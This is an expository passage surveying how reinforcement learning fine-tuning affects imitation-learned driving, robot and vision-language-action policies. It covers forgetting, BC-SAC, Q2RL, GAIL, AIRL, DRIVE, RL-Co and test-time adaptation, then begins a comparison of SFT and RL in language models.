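A policy can also lose skills before it has a chance to use them. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, describe a robot that can already pick up and move objects but now has to open a drawer first. At the start of fine-tuning it never gets the drawer open, so it practises only on the drawer. Because the same network weights control both skills, the changes that make it better at opening the drawer damage its ability to pick up objects.

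The same thing can happen to a clone that has learned every stage of a task slightly imperfectly. Compounding errors keep it from reaching the later stages, so it practises only the early ones. A small change early in the task, such as a new starting pose for a robot arm, could plausibly have the same effect.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested fine-tuning in three settings:

- **NetHack**, a game set in a dungeon with random layouts. The starting policy was a clone of AutoAscend, a rule-based program, trained on 115 billion recorded steps. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning with a version of PPO made it worse, and it did not recover.
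- **Montezuma's Revenge**, a game with a series of rooms. The starting policy had learned to play from Room 7 onwards, and fine-tuning began in the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. It improved once the policy reached that room again, after about 20 million steps, but did not return to its original level.
- **A robot task from the Meta-World benchmark**, in which an arm has to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push an object around a wall. The starting policy was good at the last two stages. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate at the last stage had fallen to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch.

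One remedy, rehearsal, is to store states from the original training with the original policy's actions, and to penalise the new policy during fine-tuning for departing from those actions. With rehearsal, the robot completed all four stages in 80% of attempts. *Kickstarting* uses a similar penalty, but in the states that the policy currently visits. It worked best in NetHack, where it raised the score to over 10,000 points, but failed in the other two settings, where the original policy had never learned the opening stages. In those stages, the penalty made the new policy copy the original's useless actions.

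Kickstarting was also less effective than rehearsal at preserving skills that the policy needs only later. On a puzzle level deep in the NetHack dungeon, the kickstarted policy had trouble maintaining performance because early practice included no such levels, whereas rehearsal kept the solution in the training data.

Wołczyk and colleagues note that both penalties can limit a policy's improvement if the original policy was poor. This is a greater concern after the dynamics change, because a stored action that was right when the expert took it may now be wrong. Rehearsal would then preserve the error that RL is supposed to correct.

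### Train on both objectives at once

Instead of cloning first, a developer can keep the copying objective throughout RL. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, did this for a driving policy with an algorithm called BC-SAC. Its overall aim is to maximise

(average discounted reward over the policy's own drives) + λ × (average of log π(a | s) over the expert's recorded drives).

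The RL part is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains two networks. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The *actor* is the policy itself, and it learns to choose actions with a high Q. In BC-SAC, the actor maximises

average of [Q(s, a) + H(π(· | s))] + λ × average of log π(a | s).

H is the *entropy*, which measures how random the policy's choice is. Including it encourages exploration. The first average uses the policy's own experience, and the second uses the expert's recordings.

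A simple case shows what the weight λ does. Suppose that in a certain state the expert always took action A, but action B would earn g more in return. If the policy takes A with probability p, then, leaving out the entropy term, the part of the objective that depends on p is (1 − p) × g + λ × log p. This is largest at p = λ/g, or at p = 1 if λ is greater than g. For an action that would earn 1 more point:

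| Weight λ | Probability of the expert's action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

A larger λ therefore makes the policy give up more reward to copy the expert. An intermediate weight worked best for Lu and colleagues, but they had to find it by trial and error.

The balance also varies between states. In states that resemble the recordings, both terms guide the policy. In unfamiliar states the copying term has no data, so the policy depends mainly on the reward. This is useful when the policy can observe the change. Otherwise, as with the wet road and no sensor, the state looks familiar and the copying term still favours the expert's old action.

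### Incomplete rewards

BC-SAC's reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. The car loses points if it comes within 1 metre of another vehicle, and loses more the closer it gets. It also loses points within 1 metre of the road's edge, up to 2 points once it is 1 metre off the road. The reward doesn't cover making progress, obeying traffic rules or driving smoothly, so the policy has to learn these from the recordings.

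When Lu and colleagues trained on the hardest tenth of their scenes and tested on a general sample, the policy trained with SAC alone covered 71% of the distance that the human driver had covered, compared with 98% for the imitation-only policy and 88% for BC-SAC. It also swerved more and accelerated abruptly. The reward favored staying away from other cars, which is easier for a car that hardly moves. Adding a small reward for progress made BC-SAC go considerably further without much loss of safety, but a large one made it worse overall.

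Another difficulty is that the other road users in the simulator repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the car. In one scene, the RL-only policy slowed down in a junction and another vehicle drove into it from behind, where a real driver might have braked. A policy trained in such a simulator learns to avoid accidents with traffic that never gives way, so it may not learn the best way to drive among people.

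### Keep the clone and learn beside it

The developer can also leave the clone unchanged and train a *residual* policy, which learns a correction to add to each of the clone's actions. The developer has to choose a maximum correction for each task. The policy may lose the clone's skills if this limit is too high, and it can't learn a substantially different movement if the limit is too low.

Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, avoid this choice with a method called Q2RL, which trains a separate RL policy and switches between it and the clone:

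1. The clone performs the task a few times in the environment where it will work. From the rewards, a network learns V(s), the return to expect from each state if the clone continues.
2. The algorithm uses V and the clone's action probabilities to estimate Q_BC(s, a), the expected return if the robot takes action a and the clone then takes over. This estimate stays fixed.
3. A second estimate, Q_RL, starts as a copy of the first, but continues to learn.
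4. At every step, the clone and the RL policy each propose an action. The robot takes the clone's action if its Q_BC is higher than the Q_RL of the other action, and otherwise takes the RL policy's action.
5. The results of both kinds of action train Q_RL and the RL policy, which also has a copying term to keep it near the clone.

Step 2 is unusual, because a clone contains no information about rewards. Dodeja and colleagues assume that the expert chose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is a constant. Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + c, where c is the same for every action in that state. The average of Q over the clone's actions must equal V(s), which fixes c and gives

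Q_BC(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a | s) + α H(π(· | s)).

For example, suppose the clone succeeds half the time from some state, so V = 0.5, and chooses there between two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With α = 1, the value that Dodeja and colleagues use, the estimates are 0.78 and −0.61. Weighted by the actions' probabilities, they average to 0.5, which matches V. But if success earns 1 and failure 0, no action can have an expected return of −0.61, so the estimates are better read as a rough ranking of the actions.

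After the environment changes, V is based on the new conditions, but the ranking of actions is still based on the old demonstrations. Where the clone now tends to fail, V is low, so the RL policy's actions can be chosen more easily. The ranking could be wrong if the change affects which action is best.

An earlier method, IBRL, also switches between a clone and an RL policy, but it rates both with a single network that starts out random. Early in training, this network can rate bad actions highly, so IBRL needs the expert's data in its memory to correct the ratings.

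An earlier version of *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* reports tests on a real robot arm, with 50 to 100 demonstrations per task and 20 test attempts per method. One task was to collect two parts from separate bins and place them in a tray. The demonstrations had one object in each bin, but the tests had two, in new positions. Q2RL doubled the clone's success rate. In typical attempts, the clone moved the arm between the bins, while the RL policy grasped the parts from their new positions. IBRL never succeeded at this task. Q2RL also raised the clone's success rate by a factor of 1.4 at inserting a peg, to 100%, and by a factor of 3.75 at assembling a pipe.

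The robot practised for up to 2.5 hours in the changed set-up, while a person reset the objects and signalled each success. The result shows that a policy can adapt to a change after practising with it, but not that it would cope with a further change.

In a simulated door-opening task, another RL method performed better than Q2RL. According to the paper, that method's movement would have been infeasible on a real robot, while Q2RL's was closer to the human one. The copying term can therefore keep a policy from exploiting faults in a simulator, though it may also limit the score. Q2RL also needs a clone that outputs the probabilities of its actions, which diffusion policies do not readily provide.

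### Matching the expert's states

Sometimes nobody can write down a suitable reward. GAIL, the adversarial method from the MAGICAL tests, derives a training signal from the demonstrations instead. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, base it on the *occupancy measure*:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over all steps t.

This is the expected number of times that the policy reaches state s and takes action a, with later visits counting for less. Cloning compares only actions, and only in states the expert visited. Matching occupancy measures also requires the learner to visit those states about as often as the expert did. In the earlier example, the learner spends 2% of its time half a metre to the left of centre, while the expert spends only 0.1%. This difference counts as an error even if the learner always steers correctly there.

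GAIL alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the learner's state–action pairs from the expert's and training the learner by RL to produce pairs that it mistakes for the expert's. In the driving example, the learner is left of centre 20 times as often as the expert. If both steer the same way there, the best possible classifier gives a probability of 2/(2 + 0.1), or about 95%, that a pair from that position came from the learner. The learner gets a low reward for such pairs, so it learns to avoid or leave that position. If the learner's and expert's occupancy measures become identical, the best classifier gives a probability of 50% for every pair.

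Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a two-legged humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL reduces the need for demonstrations, but it took about as much time in the environment as training the expert by RL with the true reward.

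GAIL also helps little when the dynamics change after training. The final classifier outputs 50% everywhere, so it contains no goal to guide a new policy. Rerunning GAIL on a wet road with the dry-road demonstrations would penalise the car for braking early, because the expert never did.

### Inferring a goal that transfers

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward that the expert was pursuing, so that a new policy can pursue it under new conditions. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole task these additions cancel out, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. One therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the recovered reward contains such additions.

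Rewards learned from demonstrations can become harmful when the dynamics change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that a simple adversarial method can learn the reward log π_E(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action. If the expert went left around a wall 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, going left earns −0.01 and going right earns −4.6. If the wall is then moved so that only the right-hand way is open, this reward still favours going left, because it encodes the expert's habit instead of the goal, much as cloning does.

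Their own method, AIRL, also alternates between a classifier and RL, but splits the learned signal into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward g depends only on the state, so it cannot reward the action of going left itself. The function h absorbs the additions to the reward that cancel out, and the developer discards h when training a policy in another environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected.

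They tested the idea by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a small maze, the way round a wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced policies that reached the goal. In the other test, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, the robot learned a new way to move, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the original GAIL policy.

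The comparison with GAIL is uneven because its policy was not trained with the disabled legs. The versions of AIRL whose reward also depended on the action are a better comparison. Their policies were trained in the new environment too, but they failed in both tests. So training in the new environment was not enough without a reward that suited it.

Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance. On HalfCheetah, a running task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one, with no change to the environment. A state-only reward cannot depend on the actions taken, such as by favoring those that use less force, which may explain some of this difference.

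An inferred goal can also go out of date. In the bus-lane example, a reward learned from older drives still favours the reserved lane, so more practice with that reward will only make the car better at staying there.

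## Does adding reinforcement learning make driving and robot policies more robust?

A policy trained further with reinforcement learning (RL) usually does better than the imitation policy it started from, even if the environment doesn't change. Judging whether it is also more robust requires comparing how much performance each policy loses after a change. It also requires checking how much experience each policy had, because the RL policy often has far more.

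### Dangerous scenes in driving

In 2022, Lu and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo ran an early large-scale test using BC-SAC. Their recordings covered more than 100,000 miles driven by a fleet of vehicles in San Francisco and were cut into ten-second segments. The copying term used these recordings, and the reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road.

Most driving is uneventful, so a classifier was trained to find the dangerous segments. It learned to predict the labels that people had given to about 86,000 segments, marking each as dangerous or not. In the dangerous ones, an existing Waymo planning program had crashed or nearly crashed when it drove the segment again in simulation. The classifier then ranked four million other segments by difficulty.

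The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car collided with something or left the road. All four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Method | Practises in the simulator | Has a reward | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | General sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | No | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
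| Adversarial imitation | Yes | No | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 |
| RL alone | Yes | Yes | 4.33 | 4.11 | 5.60 |
| BC-SAC | Yes | Yes | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 |

The study's headline result, a reduction of over 38% in failures, compares BC-SAC with adversarial imitation in the hardest 1%. That is roughly 31 failures for BC-SAC and 51 for adversarial imitation on about 1,200 test segments. The reduction is 55% compared with plain cloning, but adversarial imitation is the more informative baseline because it, like BC-SAC, practises in the simulator and experiences the consequences of its own errors. Its remaining disadvantage therefore probably has more to do with the missing penalty for collisions.

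The choice of training segments mattered about as much as the reward. Adversarial imitation failed in 7.28% of the hardest test segments when it trained on all the segments. Training on only the hardest tenth reduced its failures by 42% without any reward. The same change lowered BC-SAC's failure rate from 3.72% to 2.59%.

On the general sample, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than adversarial imitation, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The reward therefore helped mainly in dangerous scenes, and this benefit came with the slower progress described in the previous section.

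Some of BC-SAC's remaining failures may be artefacts of the simulator, where other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of 40 failures from each method by cause. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures, another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. Adversarial imitation had six failures of this kind, but it clipped objects or left the road 24 times, compared with ten for BC-SAC.

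The 38% reduction is evidence that a reward helps in rare scenes, where demonstrations are scarce. We can't infer from it how BC-SAC would drive in a changed environment, such as on a wet road or in another city. The test segments came from the same city as the training segments, the simulator moved the car according to the same equations, and the training set deliberately included dangerous scenes.

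*IGDrivSim* (2024) tests a learner that sees less than the expert did and so cannot always copy it exactly. Adding an RL term to cloning, weighted 0.05 against 1 for the copying term, improved the safety metrics. This supports using rewards when exact copying is impossible, but this test also kept the roads the same.

Driving models are not always trained with RL. The openpilot model in *LaWanle*, for example, learns from corrections, as in DAgger, rather than from a reward.

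### A robot arm in changed scenes

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested actual changes one at a time. They used OpenVLA, one of the models in the LIBERO-Plus tests, to control a simulated arm that had to pick up a named object and put it on a plate. During training, they varied the object and the table's appearance, with 16 options for each, as well as the positions of the object and plate.

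Both policies started from an OpenVLA model briefly warmed up on 140 demonstrations. One then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. The researchers had tried up to 64,000 demonstrations, but performance levelled off at about 16,000. They also removed the planner's actions in which the arm hardly moved, about a third of the total, because the policy otherwise tended to get stuck.

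The other policy was trained with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. PPO did better than GRPO and DPO, two RL methods that are common for language models. GRPO rates an attempt against others in its group, and DPO learns from pairs of better and worse attempts.

The table shows success rates from some of the tests. The last two columns show how far each policy's success rate fell, as a share of its rate under training conditions.

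| Test | SFT | RL | Relative loss, SFT | Relative loss, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
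| Choice between two unseen objects | 29.7% | 57.8% | 62% | 38% |
| Object and plate in unseen positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 27% | 14% |
| Unseen starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

Liu and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable under training conditions, but their detailed results show the RL policy ahead by nearly 16 percentage points. This gap affects how the other results compare. On an unseen table, the RL policy succeeded more often, but it lost a slightly larger share of its original success than the cloned policy did.

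On average across the five visual tests, both policies kept about 82% of their original success, so the RL policy did better under visual changes only because it started from a higher success rate. In the three tests that changed the positions or the robot's starting pose, the RL policy kept 83% of its original success and the cloned policy kept 51%. In the seven tests with different objects, plates or instructions, the RL policy kept 78% and the cloned policy kept 69%.

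The recorded movements may explain why the difference was largest when positions changed. The clone's arm stayed close to the planner's paths, while the RL policy had practised over a wider area and with more hand orientations. If the object moved after the arm had started towards it, the clone often continued without adjusting, whereas the RL policy had learned to correct failed grasps. The planner's demonstrations probably included no such corrections, just as ALVINN's competent driver never showed how to return to the middle of the road.

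This problem affected the clone even under training conditions. It grasped the right object in 92% of attempts but completed the task in only 78%. The RL policy grasped the right object in 97% of attempts and completed the task in 94%.

The starting pose was fixed throughout training, so the result for unseen poses is good evidence that practice can prepare a policy for a change that was absent from training. But none of the tests changed the dynamics, such as the object's weight or the motors' response, and they covered only one kind of task, in a simulator. The demonstrations also came from a planner, and human demonstrations might have been more varied.

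### A stronger clone and cheaper practice

The size of RL's advantage also depends on how well the researchers train the clone. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the experiment with only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped supervised training after 7,500 updates instead of 60,000. Their clone did better than the original, which had probably fitted the planner's demonstrations too closely.

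They also tried three ways of combining the clone with PPO, to reduce the amount of practice:

| Training | Practice steps | Training conditions | Positions and poses | Objects and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% |
| PPO, starting from the SFT policy | 1 million | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% |
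| PPO, with a penalty for departing from the SFT policy | 1 million | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% |
| PPO, with continued copying of the demonstrations | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% |

Against this stronger clone, RL's advantage in the visual tests almost disappeared. The clone scored 74% and PPO scored 76% after two million steps, although PPO had started from a higher level. In the tests with changed positions and poses, PPO still led 82% to 46%. RL therefore seems to help much more reliably with changes that call for a different movement than with changes of appearance.

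PPO also needed a lot of training. After one million steps, it still performed worse than the cloned policy under training conditions and in the visual tests. A developer who stopped there could easily have concluded that RL was not worth the extra training.

Penalizing the policy for departing from the SFT policy, a form of kickstarting, halved the amount of practice needed. The penalty stays at full weight for the first 100,000 steps, then falls steadily to zero at step 300,000. The SFT policy therefore guides learning while rewards are still rare, but doesn't limit it later.

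Starting PPO directly from the SFT policy reached only 51% in the tests with changed positions and poses. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the policy becomes harder to change once it has fitted the demonstrations closely. In their set-up, training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Lack of exploration could also explain the result, since a policy that closely follows the planner's paths rarely tries anything else. They did not test which explanation is right.

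The evidence for the best settings is thin because each result comes from only one or two training runs. Reducing the penalty's initial weight from 0.6 to 0.1 lowered the average success rate in changed conditions from 77% to 52%, well below the 64% that PPO reached with no penalty. There is no obvious reason why a weak penalty would do worse than both a strong one and none, so the drop may partly reflect variation between runs.

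### More ways to succeed

In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that as RL training of π₀ and π₀.₅ continued, each policy's attempts at the same task became more alike overall, but its successful attempts became more varied. Over the same period, π₀'s success rate rose from 41% to 75% and π₀.₅'s from 52% to 77%. The greater variety among successful attempts may be surprising, because RL makes actions more likely if they earn more reward and so might be expected to leave the policy with a single way of doing each task.

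They then gave the cloned and RL-trained versions of π₀ up to 256 attempts at each of 32 combinations of task and starting arrangement. With only a few attempts, the RL policy was much more likely to succeed at least once. With many attempts, the clone nearly caught up. For example, a policy that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but a robot that gets only one attempt would fail 95% of the time. In these tests, RL mostly made the policy much more reliable at producing solutions that the clone could already find.

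Li and colleagues also measured how many different solutions each policy found, using the clone's successes as the reference set. The RL policy found more of these solutions in a few attempts. The measure does not show whether RL discovered new solutions, because it counts only those the clone had found.

A policy with several ways to succeed might have an alternative when a change rules one of them out. Li and colleagues therefore developed DRIVE, which adds a bonus for unusual successes:

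1. The policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting arrangement.
2. The algorithm measures how similar each attempt is to the others, allowing for differences in speed, so that a slower version of the same movement does not count as a new solution.
3. It scales the differences so that, among the successful attempts, the most ordinary one scores 0 and the most unusual one scores 1. Failures always score 0.
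4. It multiplies the score by a small weight, such as 0.1, and adds it to the reward.

If three successful attempts have average similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the rest of the group, their bonuses are about 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus does not change which policy is best, relying on the kind of reward additions described in the previous section, which cancel out over a task. But their formula leaves a net bonus at the end of each successful attempt, and this is larger for unusual successes, so it can favour a slightly less reliable policy. Suppose success earns 1 point and varied successes earn an average bonus of 0.05. A policy that succeeds in varied ways 96% of the time then earns about 1.01 points per attempt, while one that always succeeds in the same way earns 1.

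The table gives average success rates on three sets of simulated tasks, including LIBERO-Plus and a version of Liu and colleagues' tests. On LIBERO-Plus, the policies were trained with some values of each change and tested with others, so these changes were not entirely new.

| Model | Training | Practised conditions | Held-out conditions | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | SFT | 36.6% | 29.2% | 80% |
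| π₀ | SFT, then PPO | 66.6% | 48.1% | 72% |
| π₀ | SFT, then DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% | 77% |
| π₀.₅ | SFT | 66.6% | 57.9% | 87% |
| π₀.₅ | SFT, then PPO | 85.9% | 71.1% | 83% |
| π₀.₅ | SFT, then DRIVE | 88.2% | 73.1% | 83% |

Ordinary PPO raised success in the held-out conditions by 19 percentage points for π₀ and 13 for π₀.₅. But both models gained even more in the conditions they had practised, so they kept a smaller fraction of their success in the held-out conditions than the behaviour-cloned policies did.

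Across all the changes in Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA kept 70% of its success after SFT and 80% after RL. In Li and colleagues' version of these tests, π₀ kept 53% after SFT and 54% after RL, while π₀.₅ kept 62% and 60%. These averages could hide a larger benefit for changed positions, but they are a reason not to expect RL to reduce the relative loss in every model.

The diversity bonus added another 5.3 points for π₀ and 2.0 for π₀.₅ in held-out conditions. A simpler change to PPO, which allows larger increases in an action's probability, did almost as well for π₀.₅, at 72.6%. During training, success in practised conditions mostly improved, but success in held-out conditions went up and down. A developer who looks only at the practised conditions could therefore keep training past the most robust version.

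### From the simulator to a real robot

Most of this practice takes place in simulators, because a real robot is slow, can break things and needs someone to reset the scene. Moving a policy to a real robot is itself an environment shift, since the images and dynamics differ from those in the simulator.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, address this by using real demonstrations throughout training. Their method, RL-Co, first applies SFT to a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. The policy then practises in the simulator, while training minimises

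RL loss + β × copying loss on the real demonstrations.

The second term keeps the policy tied to real images and movements, and β sets its weight. BC-SAC also combines a reward with imitation, but its demonstrations and practice cover the same kind of scenes, whereas here the reward comes from one environment and the demonstrations from another.

Shi and colleagues tested the policies on a real arm that had to put an object in a bowl, push the cube named in the instruction, and open and close a drawer. The average success rates were:

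| Training | OpenVLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| SFT on real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Without real demonstrations in either stage, π₀.₅ succeeded in only 6.3% of real attempts at putting an object in the bowl, compared with 81.3% for the full method. RL in the simulator alone did not prepare the policy for the real environment. When training skipped the task-specific SFT and started with the second stage, the policy almost never succeeded, even after several million steps.

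They also changed the real bowl task by using unfamiliar objects, and by starting the robot's hand 5 cm from its usual place and rotated by 30 degrees. RL-Co had the highest success rate after each change, and its success rate dropped the least. The result for starting poses agrees with Liu and colleagues', this time on a physical robot, but it comes from small changes to a single task.

More varied images did not give the same benefit. Under normal conditions on this task, π₀.₅ succeeded in 71.9% of attempts after SFT on real demonstrations alone, and in 67.2% when 1,000 copies of these demonstrations with an altered appearance were added. It succeeded in 81.3% with RL-Co, so that improvement probably came from better movements. However, each result comes from one trained policy, and the drawer tasks had only 20 attempts each.

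RL-Co can also save human work. With 20 real demonstrations, it opened the drawer more often than SFT did with 200. Collecting 200 demonstrations takes about two working days, while building the simulator took about one day for all four tasks. Generating the simulated demonstrations and running RL for the drawer took another 11 hours of unattended computing.

DRIVE's real-robot test gives weaker evidence about robustness. After practice in a matching simulator, a two-armed robot had to press a bell and a stapler. With extra objects, a new tabletop or different lighting, it succeeded in 88 of 120 attempts with DRIVE and 77 of 120 with ordinary PPO. A difference this size could fairly easily arise by chance. The test also included no comparison with SFT and changed only the appearance of the scene.

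### More practice or a better objective?

In most of these comparisons, the RL policy had more experience than the imitation policy:

| Comparison | Experience of the imitation policy | Experience of the RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| BC-SAC and cloning | Recordings | Recordings and simulated practice |
| BC-SAC and adversarial imitation | Recordings and simulated practice | Recordings and simulated practice |
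| Liu and colleagues | 16,000 demonstrations, or about 0.3 million steps | Practice, which overtook SFT after about 0.4 million steps |
| Poyarkov and colleagues | 2,000 demonstrations | 1 or 2 million steps of practice, some with the demonstrations as well |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations | The same SFT policy, then practice |
| Shi and colleagues, main test | Real and simulated demonstrations | The same demonstrations, then practice |
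| Shi and colleagues, drawer test | Real demonstrations and 160,000 steps recorded from an RL policy | Real demonstrations and about as many simulated steps |

The advantage of RL in Liu and colleagues' result must come from the kind of experience or the objective, because the amount of data alone cannot explain it. Their RL policy overtook the clone on unseen objects and tables after about 0.4 million steps, only slightly more than the clone's demonstrations contained. Giving the clone 64,000 demonstrations, or about 1.26 million steps, did not improve it further.

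Shi and colleagues tested this more directly with the drawer. They recorded 160,000 steps from a policy trained by RL and used them for SFT, together with the same 20 real demonstrations. This gave a success rate of 20%, compared with 10% for SFT on the usual simulated demonstrations and 65% for RL-Co, which used about the same number of simulated steps. Copying a good RL policy was much less effective here than training with RL-Co. On the bowl task, copying reached 75.0% and RL-Co 81.3%, so the size of the benefit varies.

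Neither experiment shows that the policy needs a reward. An expert could instead give the policy the right action for each state it reaches during practice, as in DAgger. Liu and colleagues' motion planner could perhaps have supplied these actions, including for states after a failed grasp. Comparing PPO and DAgger with equal amounts of practice would show how much the reward helps beyond letting the policy encounter its own errors.

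Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π₀, uses both kinds of feedback on real robots in a method called Recap, described in *π∗₀.₆* (2025). An expert steps in to show the robot how to fix a mistake, and a second network estimates which of the robot's own actions made success more likely. Physical Intelligence explains that a policy that simply copied its own earlier attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes. Recap therefore labels each action as better or worse than expected during training, and later prompts the policy to produce the better kind. It collects a batch of experience, retrains the model and repeats, instead of updating the policy continuously.

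On some of the harder tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved the number of failures. This is strong evidence that learning from experience works outside a simulator. But the gains come from corrections and RL together, and they measure how much the robot improved through practice, not how well it copes with later changes.

Physical Intelligence's later model, *π0.7* (2026), can do some tasks that were not in its training data, such as using new kitchen appliances. It also folded laundry with a robot for which the training data had no laundry recordings. These are much larger changes than a moved camera or a new starting pose. These results show that a general model can sometimes adapt without further practice, but they do not show how much RL contributes.

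### Learning during the task

All the policies discussed so far stop learning before the test. In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the policy keep learning while it attempts an unfamiliar task. This could help with unexpected changes, because the policy learns from the changed environment.

A reward for completing the task would arrive too late to help. Their method, TT-VLA, instead uses a separate pretrained model that looks at the camera images and the instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. If p_t is this estimate after step t, the reward is

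r_t = p_t − p_(t−1).

If the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the policy receives a reward of 0.05 and the last action becomes more likely. If the estimate then falls to 0.38, the reward is −0.07. The policy updates its weights every eight steps, with the same limit on changes as in PPO.

PPO normally compares the reward with what it expected, but here that comparison could remove the signal altogether. Suppose the second network predicts that the remaining reward equals the remaining progress, 1 − p. Without discounting, the advantage of an action is then

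(p_t − p_(t−1)) + (1 − p_t) − (1 − p_(t−1)) = 0.

Every action would seem exactly as good as expected, so the policy would learn nothing. TT-VLA avoids this by using the immediate reward as the advantage, but this ignores later consequences. If the hand has to move away from an object to get a better grip, the estimate may fall and the policy may learn to avoid a useful movement.

Learning during the attempt raised average success by only about 1 to 4 percentage points across four models and the same three groups of changes as in the 2025 OpenVLA experiment. With changed positions and poses, OpenVLA improved from 36.4% to 39.8%, and the version that had already practised with PPO improved from 81.5% to 84.2%. Practice before deployment therefore helped far more than learning during the attempt, though the two can be combined.

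Some of the individual gains are too small to mean much. With unseen starting poses, OpenVLA improved from 41.3% to 42.1%, which is two more successes in 240 attempts. Changyu Liu and colleagues also chose the eight-step interval by comparing results on three of the tasks they report, which slightly favours their method. On a real robot arm, TT-VLA did better than unmodified OpenVLA over nine unfamiliar tasks, with ten attempts at each.

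In one real-world attempt, the arm picked up a banana but then started to move away from the plate. The estimated progress fell, the policy changed course, and the arm put the banana on the plate. Such a correction depends on the progress model working in the changed scene. If new lighting or an unfamiliar camera angle causes errors in that model too, the policy will learn from the wrong reward.

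## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than copying in language models?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on written answers trains a language model to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the question and the answer so far. This makes it behavioural cloning with the writer as the expert. The environment changes when the prompt contains a new rule, a reworded task or a harder problem.

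*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) under such changes, and its title became a common summary of the difference. Later experiments found that SFT can generalise as well as RL with different training data.

### A card game with a new rule

In the card game GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value once. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

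Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a king and a 6:

- Training rule (1, 3, 10, 6): 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24.
- Test rule (1, 3, 13, 6): (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

Under the test rule, the training formula gives 33. The model has to read the new rule and find another formula, using numbers above 10 that never appeared in training.

In the other task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through the streets of a real city. It answers with compass directions such as "northwest" in training and with turns such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

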